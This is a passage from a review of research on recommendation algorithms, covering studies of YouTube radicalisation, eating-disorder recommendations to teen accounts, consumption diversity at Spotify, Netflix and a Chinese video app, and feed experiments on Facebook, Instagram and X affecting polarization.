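An account of this kind follows every recommendation. If 2% of recommendations led to an extreme channel, an account that followed 20 in a row would have a 33% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Now suppose a person follows only half of the recommendations, and rejects nine in ten of the extreme ones they would otherwise follow. Their chance of reaching an extreme channel is 0.1% at each step (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1) and about 2% over 20 steps.

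The training is also unrealistic, because few people watch 100 political videos in a row from one side and nothing else. A viewing history that included football, recipes and music would give the recommender other things to suggest. An audit also compares the last videos in a trail of recommendations with the first, rather than with what people would have found for themselves.

Other errors would make the tests understate how often viewers reach extreme videos. The accounts weren't signed in, watched only half a minute of each video and never pressed a button, so YouTube knew less about them than about a devoted viewer. A person already attracted to extreme videos might also choose them more often than a program that takes whatever comes next.

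### What people watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied what more than 300,000 Americans chose to watch, using web browsing records that a research company collected from January 2016 to December 2019. Most news viewing on YouTube went to mainstream and largely centrist sources. The far-right audience was more engaged than average, but it remained a small and stable share of news viewers throughout the four years. That share should have grown if YouTube had been turning large numbers of people into far-right viewers.

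The researchers also reasoned that if recommendations led people to the far right, far-right videos should become more common towards the end of long sessions, but they found no such pattern. Viewers of far-right videos also tended to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they were already interested in far-right ideas. However, some may have first met these ideas on YouTube and then read about them elsewhere. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics, did grow steadily, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no clear evidence that these channels led people to the far right.

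The records didn't include the recommendations people saw. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to log both viewing and recommendations for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). They recruited 1,181 Americans in 2020 and had survey answers about the participants' attitudes to women and to racial minorities.

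About 15% of the participants watched a video from an "alternative" channel, the researchers' term for one that can serve as a gateway to extremism, and about 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Most of the viewing of both kinds of channel came from people who already had high levels of resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these videos, and rarely clicked on the recommendations they did see.

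This is strong evidence against a common route from harmless videos to extremist ones in 2020. It also shows that YouTube helped extremist channels keep their audience, because subscribing to a channel brings more recommendations for its videos. People who have already found such a channel could be radicalised further this way. The study can't show whether this happened, because it measured participants' resentment beforehand and didn't test whether viewing increased it.

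### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Hosseinmardi and colleagues later used bots to compare what people actually watched with what they would have watched if, starting from the same histories, they had only followed recommendations. The final version of the study appeared in 2024. The histories came from a pool of 87,988 users, with browsing from October 2021 to December 2022.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person did, so in this comparison the recommender moderated viewers' own preference for partisan videos. The difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content.

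This result is partly expected, because YouTube mixes popular and general material into its suggestions and the people with the most partisan diets have the most room to become moderate. The person's own choices also included videos picked from YouTube's recommendations, so the recommender influenced both sides of the comparison. A recommender could offer mostly moderate videos and still supply the one partisan video that a particular viewer was sure to pick. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that a passive viewer who lets YouTube choose what plays next will drift to the extremes.

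In a second experiment, bots with partisan viewing histories switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant, regardless of the bots' earlier histories. Home page recommendations changed more gradually.

### Whether opinions change

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) measured changes of opinion, which none of these studies did, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked and worked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos. They started with YouTube's own recommendations and altered them at random, so that some people had a balanced choice and others had a slanted one or a sequence meant to imitate a rabbit hole. Almost 9,000 people took part in four experiments, which together involved more than 130,000 altered recommendations.

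The slanted recommendations had little effect on what people thought about policies such as gun control and the minimum wage, and opinions did not shift consistently in any direction. The researchers argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that algorithms polarise people.

Their evidence is good, but only for short periods of watching videos on familiar political disputes. Most American adults have heard the arguments about guns many times, so one more session is unlikely to change their views. The results may not apply to a lonely teenager who watches white-nationalist videos for a year, and no ethics board would let researchers assign anyone to do that. Naijia Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects. Longer experiments on attitudes exist for Facebook and X, but not for YouTube.

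### A small group in a large average

A recommender can seriously harm a small share of its users even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose it makes 999 out of 1,000 viewers more moderate by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and pushes the remaining one towards the extreme by 0.5. The average change is about 0.0095 towards moderation. On a site with a billion users, this recommender would push a million people towards the extreme.

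Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that about 0.6% of participants accounted for some 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. In their sample of 1,181, that is roughly seven people, too few to estimate how often recommendations start such a habit. Even if a study of that size found no cases of radicalisation, the true rate could be as high as about one in 400, at the usual 95% confidence level.

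Larger panels help, and so does studying the people most at risk separately, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with heavy partisan viewers. But researchers can do this only for groups they can identify. If the vulnerable people are those who have recently lost a job or a friend, researchers cannot identify them from browsing records.

### Before and after 2019

Most of the better-designed studies cover the period after January 2019, when YouTube began to demote borderline videos. The company says this change cut viewing of these videos through recommendations by 70% in the United States.

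| Study | Period covered | Records recommendations | Records people's choices | Measures change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaslot's program | 2016 | Yes, with no viewing history | No | No |
| Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues | Comments over many years, recommendations in mid-2019 | Yes, with no viewing history | Comments only | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016 to 2019 | No | Yes | No |
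| Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | 2020 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Haroon and colleagues | Before August 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021 and 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naijia Liu and colleagues | After 2019 | Yes, altered at random | Yes, on an imitation of YouTube | Yes |

If YouTube's own figure is roughly right, the system studied in 2020 had just stopped doing much of what Tufekci described. She could therefore have been right in 2018 even if a 2020 study found few extreme recommendations. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues make this point and say the 2019 changes may explain their result.

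The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are the best evidence for the earlier period. They make mass conversion to the far right unlikely, since the far-right audience didn't grow as a share of news viewers. But they don't include YouTube's recommendations, so they can't show how the people who did join that audience came to do so. Nobody outside the company can test this now, because the system of 2018 no longer exists. YouTube's logs from those years could largely answer the question, if the company kept them.

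### Can viewers turn unwanted videos off?

YouTube gives viewers several ways to object to a recommendation, including the "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and dislike buttons and the option to delete videos from their history. If these work, a viewer who notices a drift toward extreme videos can stop it.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's user controls on artificial accounts in August 2022. Each account first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, the political left, the political right or campaigning atheism. Some accounts then repeatedly pressed one of the buttons on recommended videos, while others disliked videos they had watched, deleted them from their watch history, or watched neutral news. A control group only refreshed the page.

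Watching videos on a topic filled up to half of the home page with that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of these recommendations on average, which would cut a topic's share of the page from 40% to about 5%. None of the remedies made much difference to the recommendations beside a video, but watching the topic hadn't changed those much either. Haroon and colleagues had likewise found that the home page matched a viewer's politics more closely than the "Up next" trail did, which fits poorly with the popular idea that autoplay draws viewers toward extreme videos.

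An earlier field experiment had much less encouraging results. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a Mozilla Foundation report, Ricks and McCrosky recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it secretly triggered either one of YouTube's own controls or none, chosen at random. Compared with no control, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, deleting the video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

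The two studies tested different uses of the button. The artificial accounts had stopped watching videos on the topic and pressed the button every time one came up. The volunteers pressed it on whatever annoyed them, and many presumably went on watching similar videos, which would have given YouTube the opposite signal. Liu, Wu and Resnick point out that the volunteers may also have used YouTube's own buttons. The 88% is therefore closer to what a determined person could achieve, and the 11% to what an ordinary press of the button does.

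In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% had never heard of "Not interested", the best remedy. Most of those who knew of it had used it, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, below "Don't recommend channel". All these controls also depend on the viewer wanting fewer such videos, so they don't help someone who is coming to believe a conspiracy theory and welcomes the recommendations.

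### Accounts posing as 13-year-old girls

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has tested how readily YouTube recommends videos with instructions for starving to teenagers. One such video may be enough to harm a child at risk of an eating disorder, whereas research on political radicalisation mostly concerns adults and harm that follows a long chain of events.

Researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) set up an account for a 13-year-old girl in the United States. They searched for 20 phrases connected with eating disorders and picked 100 harmful videos from the top results. They then opened each video from the girl's account and recorded the first ten recommendations beside it. The researchers judged that 344 of the 1,000 recommended videos broke YouTube's rules on eating disorders, for example by featuring a diet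 of no more than 500 calories a day. Another 294 concerned eating disorders or weight loss without breaking the rules, and 50 of the 1,000 involved suicide or self-harm.

The group's headline figure of two in three combines the first two numbers. It is less informative than the 344 because it includes films about recovery and a Stanford Medicine lecture on calories. At least two researchers agreed on each video's classification, but all the researchers worked for an organisation campaigning for tighter regulation.

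The group describes the result as a rabbit hole, but its test could not detect one. Every run started from a harmful video, and the researchers wiped the account's history before the next run, so they measured single steps and not a sequence. A panel of related videos is expected to show videos similar to the one being watched. The researchers didn't measure how many 13-year-old girls reach such a video in the first place, or how many click on the ones recommended next. But YouTube says it removes videos that promote eating disorders and keeps some others from viewers under 18. By that standard, 344 out of 1,000 is a clear failure, whatever a different recommender would have shown. When the group reported 100 of the videos, YouTube took no action on 81.

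A smaller repeat with an account in Ireland gave nearly the same proportion. Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025) reports that 33 of 100 recommendations were harmful, and that 22 of 28 reported videos were still available without restriction two weeks later. YouTube had removed two of the others, and the uploader of another three had made them private. Panels directing viewers to a helpline appeared in only two of the 27 EU countries, France and Germany.

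By 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found harmful eating disorder content in one in nine recommendations to young girls, according to its report *Up Next*, summarised in the group's *What I Wish I’d Never Seen*. The comparable figure for 2024 was one in three, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), and the new test used accounts in the United States, Britain and the EU. Some news outlets instead reported a fall from one in four to one in ten, but those numbers are for the British account alone, which was used to watch ten videos and received 100 recommendations, according to Jurnalul's *Adolescenții, victimele algoritmilor. YouTube recomandă tinerilor conținut dăunător*.

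The drop from a third to a ninth is too large to dismiss, but it is less precise than it looks. Recommendations shown beside the same video resemble each other, so 100 recommendations from ten starting videos provide less information than 100 independent ones. The result also depends on which videos the researchers start from, and the worst ones available in 2024 may since have disappeared. The group attributes the drop to new online safety laws in Britain and the EU. But the American account did about as well as the others, so if the laws were responsible, YouTube must have applied its changes outside Britain and the EU too.

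The group, which now also uses the name Center for Countering Digital Harm, did follow recommendations over time in a test of TikTok. Its *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that by the second hour, one in four posts recommended to accounts posing as 13-year-old boys broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers made the accounts behave like those of boys growing more anxious about their bodies, recommendations about suicide and self-harm became 19 times as common. This shows the system responding to signs of distress by recommending more distressing posts, but the researchers simulated the distress, so the test isn't evidence that the recommendations would have caused it.

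In reply to the 2026 report, Google said YouTube bans content that encourages eating disorders or gives instructions for them, but allows people to share stories of recovery. A YouTube spokeswoman, quoted in TVN24's *Platforma poleca nastolatkom potencjalnie szkodliwe filmy. Alarmujące wyniki badania*, called viewers' well-being the company's top priority and said it works with experts, including Britain's National Health Service. Google said it had removed the videos the group identified because they broke its rules, in effect accepting the group's judgement of them. YouTube's classifiers had missed these videos until then. Jurnalul reports that none of them had carried a helpline panel, although panels appeared on other videos about diet and body image that the group considered safe.

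## Experiments on what people consume, 2009 to 2026

Political extremism and eating disorders account for a small part of what people watch, and recommendations could also change the variety of the rest. Some people fear that recommenders confine each person to a narrow range of subjects, while others fear that they push everyone towards the same hits. Researchers can't test both concerns with a single measure, because each person's consumption can become narrower while consumption as a whole becomes more varied.

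### Narrower people, a more varied whole

In a hypothetical example, four people each play four podcast episodes a week. Their app first recommends the most popular podcasts to all of them, then switches to recommendations based on each person's taste.

| Listener | Popular recommendations | Personalised recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 comedy, 2 news | 4 comedy |
| Ben | 2 comedy, 2 news | 4 news |
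| Carla | 2 comedy, 2 news | 4 history |
| Dev | 2 comedy, 2 news | 4 sport |

Each person goes from two subjects to one, but the group goes from two subjects to four. Shannon entropy, a common measure of variety, records both changes:

entropy = −Σ *s* × ln(*s*)

Here *s* is each subject's share of listening, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each listener's entropy falls from 0.69 to 0, while the group's rises from 0.69 to 1.39. If the app made the opposite switch, each person would hear more subjects and the group would hear fewer.

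### Why recommendations might favour hits

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, explained how recommendations could make hits bigger. In their model, customers choose between two products, and the system recommends whichever has sold more to similar customers. If 90% of customers would choose a thriller over a documentary without advice, and customers follow the recommendation a quarter of the time, the thriller's share of sales settles at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25, or about 93%, once it is ahead.

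Luck matters more when recommendations have more influence. If 55% of customers prefer the thriller but customers follow recommendations three-quarters of the time, the thriller ends up with either 89% or 14% of sales, depending on which product happens to sell better early on. Recommendations can also make sales more even. If 60% prefer the thriller, customers follow recommendations a quarter of the time, and the documentary happens to sell better early on, the thriller ends up with 45% of sales.

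In simulations with 50 customers and 50 products, Fleder and Hosanagar found that recommendations could lead each person to new products while making overall sales more concentrated, because similar people discovered the same things. They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product sells equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. They noted that diversity could rise if a recommender replaced a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more.

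Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017, final version 2019) reports an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. It covered 1.1 million visitors over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of them saw a panel of products that "people who viewed this item also viewed", another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases, and the rest saw no recommendations.

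Both panels made views and purchases more concentrated across the site, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Niche products sold more than without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained more.

Individual shoppers' choices didn't become narrower, and may have become slightly more varied. This is weaker evidence than the result for the whole site, because only 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most buyers bought a single item, which is too few to show whether their purchases became more or less varied.

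### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

A later experiment at Spotify found the opposite pattern. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. The control group's row contained the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose ten podcasts for each person, based mainly on the music they had played.

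Personalisation increased podcast plays by 28.9%, from roughly 77 to 99 per thousand users. All of the increase came from more people trying a podcast, and those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy across 13 subject categories was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. The listeners in the two groups aren't strictly comparable, because personalisation attracted people who would not otherwise have listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who would have listened under either system, and found a fall of almost the same size. This estimate is less reliable than a comparison of randomly assigned groups, because the researchers had to use age, gender and time on Spotify to predict who those people were.

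The result reverses if the average includes people who played nothing, whose entropy is zero. On that measure, personalisation raised average entropy by 21%. Both figures are correct, because personalisation led more people to listen to podcasts, but those who listened kept to fewer subjects.

Listeners also became less alike in the subjects they listened to. A measure of how far each person's mix of subjects differed from the average rose by about 6%. The Gini coefficient for the thousand most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so plays were less concentrated on the biggest hits.

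Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because the two studies measured diversity differently. But the results differ even on the retail study's measure, the Gini coefficient, which fell at Spotify and rose at the shop. The control groups are a better explanation. Spotify's control group got a list of popular podcasts, while the shop's got no recommendations. Replacing a popularity list with personal suggestions should spread consumption out, as Fleder and Hosanagar had expected. The algorithms and products also differed, so two experiments can't prove that the control groups were the cause. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) still describes the evidence on consumption diversity as often conflicting.

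The effects at Spotify shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. This suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions didn't permanently change what people liked. But Spotify also removed the row for a time and then gave everyone the personalised version in late May, after which both groups had the same kind of recommendations.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

By 2025, most large services already personalised their recommendations, and engineers were mainly deciding how to improve them. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, measured how such improvements affect the range of titles people watch. All six researchers worked at Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing.

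The Netflix experiment included 8,559,252 subscribers and lasted 60 days, from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender in use at the start. The treatment group got every update the company released during the test, such as new model designs, new inputs and changes to how much plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings counted in training. None of the updates was meant to promote titles at a particular level of popularity.

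Aridor and colleagues called the 5% of titles with the most plays "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail" and everything between the "middle tail". The updates moved recommendations and plays from superstars to the middle tail and hardly affected the long tail.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
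| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per person | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

The concentration figures use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share. The index is 0.1 for ten equally popular titles and 0.5 for two.

The gains in viewing look small, but they came from about two months of routine work on a system Netflix had been improving for two decades. The earlier Netflix study *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimated that going back to matrix factorization would reduce the number of days on which users played something by 4%. The 60-day gain was about a twentieth of that.

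Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which the system recommends a hit unless it can identify something else the person would prefer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 out of 100 viewers would most enjoy a hit, 40 a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure film. The system identifies 20 of the viewers who would prefer the drama and one who would prefer the film, so it recommends the hit to the other 79. After an update, it identifies 30 of the drama's viewers and two of the film's, and recommends the hit to only 68. The drama gains most because it has a sizeable potential audience and enough viewing data for a better algorithm to find more of it. The obscure film has too few potential viewers and too little data for the update to make much difference.

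This pattern depends on the assumption that the system already reliably finds the people who prefer hits but still misses many who prefer something in the middle. Aridor and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for Netflix, but they don't expect it to hold at every stage of a recommender's development.

Viewers also watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of about 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But the share of titles they watched for 30 minutes and the share they rated positively both fell slightly. This may be because people pick their favourites first, so extra titles are likely to suit them less. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people found more to watch, but not that they enjoyed each title more.

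At Netflix, unlike at Spotify, both individual and overall variety seem to have risen, since people played a larger number of different titles and plays were less concentrated on a few of them. But the researchers counted titles, not subjects, so someone who watched three crime dramas instead of two would count as having a wider range. Under the Spotify measure, that person's range would not change.

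These results matter for the dispute about engagement objectives because Netflix trains its recommender on engagement signals such as plays and ratings, as a proxy for whether members keep subscribing. Such an objective favours hits when the system can't predict individual taste well, because a hit is then the safest guess. As predictions improve, the same objective can spread viewing across more titles, even if no one is aiming for variety. The obscure half of the catalogue still gained almost nothing, and this limit probably matters more on YouTube, where anyone can upload a video, than at Netflix, which selects its titles.

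### A week of bedtime reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a temporary change to a system that continued to learn, whereas Netflix withheld updates from its control group. One of China's largest short-video apps, with over 400 million daily users, had asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had been shown one clip, so it changed at most one recommendation per person, in an app that typically shows people 400 videos a day.

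Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treatment group were shown a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. The campaign was supposed to reduce late-night viewing, but time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75%, and total time rose by 2.18%. The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly figures, which they calculated slightly differently, show how long the increase lasted:

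| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear effect |

The night-time increase is statistically significant in all eight weeks. The evidence for an effect on total use is weaker, because some weekly estimates are barely significant and the effect is no longer detectable after week 6.

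Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting increase to what they call forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities rarely shows them celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. The campaign made the system show such a video to people who would not otherwise have been shown one. Some responded well, and the system used those responses to change what it recommended after the boost ended.

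The later recommendations fit this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the treatment group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher. The share of books fell by 2.4% and that of cars by 1.8%. These are relative changes, so gaming rose from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%. Subjects generally gained more if they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos before the experiment.

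People became more likely to watch recommended videos on almost every subject, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity entertainment, the increase should have been largest for related subjects. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each subject, though they can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general.

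They also expected the change to be largest among people who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because the differences between groups are small compared with their margins of error.

A more serious alternative is that people who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so out of habit, whatever the system learned. Luo and colleagues argue that habit wouldn't explain the new mix of subjects, but the app's ranking takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at night might get a different mix anyway. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If it came entirely from the additional 16% of users who were shown a reminder, one short clip nearly doubled their night-time use.

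Because people were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the campaign increased viewing, whatever the reason. It also shows that the effects of a temporary change to recommendations can continue after the company removes it. This could be useful, for example if a brief boost for science videos revealed an interest the system had missed. But the app ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, so it will tend to learn what increases those responses from any campaign, even one meant to reduce them. The researchers had no data on sleep or satisfaction, and better-matched videos at 3 a.m. may leave people worse off.

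The company could repeat the campaign and leave the responses to the clips out of the training data for a random half of the treated users. This would show how much of the lasting effect comes from the recommender learning from those responses. If night-time use stayed just as high in that half, habit would be the better explanation. If it returned to normal, the company could keep the reminders and prevent the later increase by not training on the responses.

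## Experiments on what people think and feel, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have measured effects on opinions, feelings and well-being by changing people's feeds and then surveying them. Most of the large experiments took place on Facebook, Instagram and X (called Twitter until July 2023), and most concerned American politics.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees.

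### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some consenting American users a chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

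On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the amount of uncivil content people saw, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Despite these changes, the surveys showed no significant difference in affective polarization, opinions on political issues or political knowledge.

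Two companion experiments on Facebook, which Iyer also summarises, had similar results. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced the proportion of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% and cut time on Facebook by about 5%. The other showed people about a third less content from like-minded sources. Neither measurably affected polarization.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped run these studies. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, states that the company could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, an academic whose job was to assess the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

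The results make a large, quick effect on polarization unlikely, at least among adults who already used the platforms, but they provide little evidence about a slow one. Tom Cunningham makes this argument in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, although he sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much. He puts the effects in these experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide increase in polarization of 1.1. If social media had caused a fifth of that increase, spread evenly over ten years, its effect would be 0.022 standard deviations a year, or less than 0.006 in three months, which is far too small for a survey to detect.

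A chronological feed also removes only part of the algorithm's influence. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and kept sharing what they found there, and publishers kept writing posts to suit the algorithm.

### A control group that changed

During the experiment, Facebook altered the algorithmic feed used as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

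Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two periods don't match exactly, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the amount of misinformation in circulation may have changed around the election. Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

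The editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, said the paper did not need a correction but that he cared about how people would cite it before the 2024 election. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The dispute mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, because the emergency measures changed one part of the feed for part of the time. But nobody can tell from this experiment how a chronological feed would compare with the algorithm Facebook uses outside emergencies.

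### Angry tweets that people didn't want

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts because they thought Twitter's ranking might affect readers' feelings even if it didn't change their general view of a party. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm selected for each of the 806 participants and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. At about that time, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

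The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side, by 0.24. They also left people feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. The results for political tweets differed from those for tweets in general:

| Algorithm compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
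|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but the political tweets it picked were much angrier, and people wanted them less. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement therefore differed most clearly from stated preferences for political tweets.

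Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A company that measures only whether people return could easily miss this, since a more emotional feed may bring them back whatever emotions it arouses.

The study recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may have faded within minutes. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm may also have influenced the chronological feed, because participants could have followed some of the accounts in it after the algorithm recommended them. If so, the comparison understates the algorithm's effect over time.

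### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and its tweets made readers happier.

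But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. Suppose a Democrat's 20 tweets include two by Republicans insulting Democrats and two by Democrats insulting Republicans. If she rejects the first pair and keeps the second, her feed contains half as much hostility, but all of it is aimed at Republicans. In the experiment, the new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and readers felt no better about either party than they did with Twitter's algorithm.

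A small change to the rule avoided much of this problem. When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues gave priority to those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. It worked because people had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. If someone said yes to 14 tweets, for example, the system could choose which ten to show. Choosing the tie-breaker requires a judgement about what is good for society, which can't be made by surveying readers about their own wishes.

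The simulation could choose only from tweets that were already in one of the two feeds, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform can choose from far more tweets, perhaps including polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing fewer hostile posts changes how people feel about the other party in general. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered the posts in their X feeds before they appeared, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

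A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the page, so people saw 91% fewer than the control group. In the other it inserted extra hostile posts, so people saw 23% more. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.11 degrees in the first experiment and cooled by 2.48 degrees in the second. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American polarization.

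The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be tiny. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if hostile posts are the cause. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

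When people were asked through the extension how they felt while reading, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. Surveys after the experiment found no such difference. Makin notes in *Scientific American* that nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasts.

These results are compatible with the ones from Facebook. A chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and on Facebook it reduced incivility while increasing untrustworthy content, so its effects may partly have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post. Because they, not X, decided which posts to move, their experiment is better evidence for the effect of hostile posts than for the effect of X's algorithm.

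### Turning X's algorithm on and off

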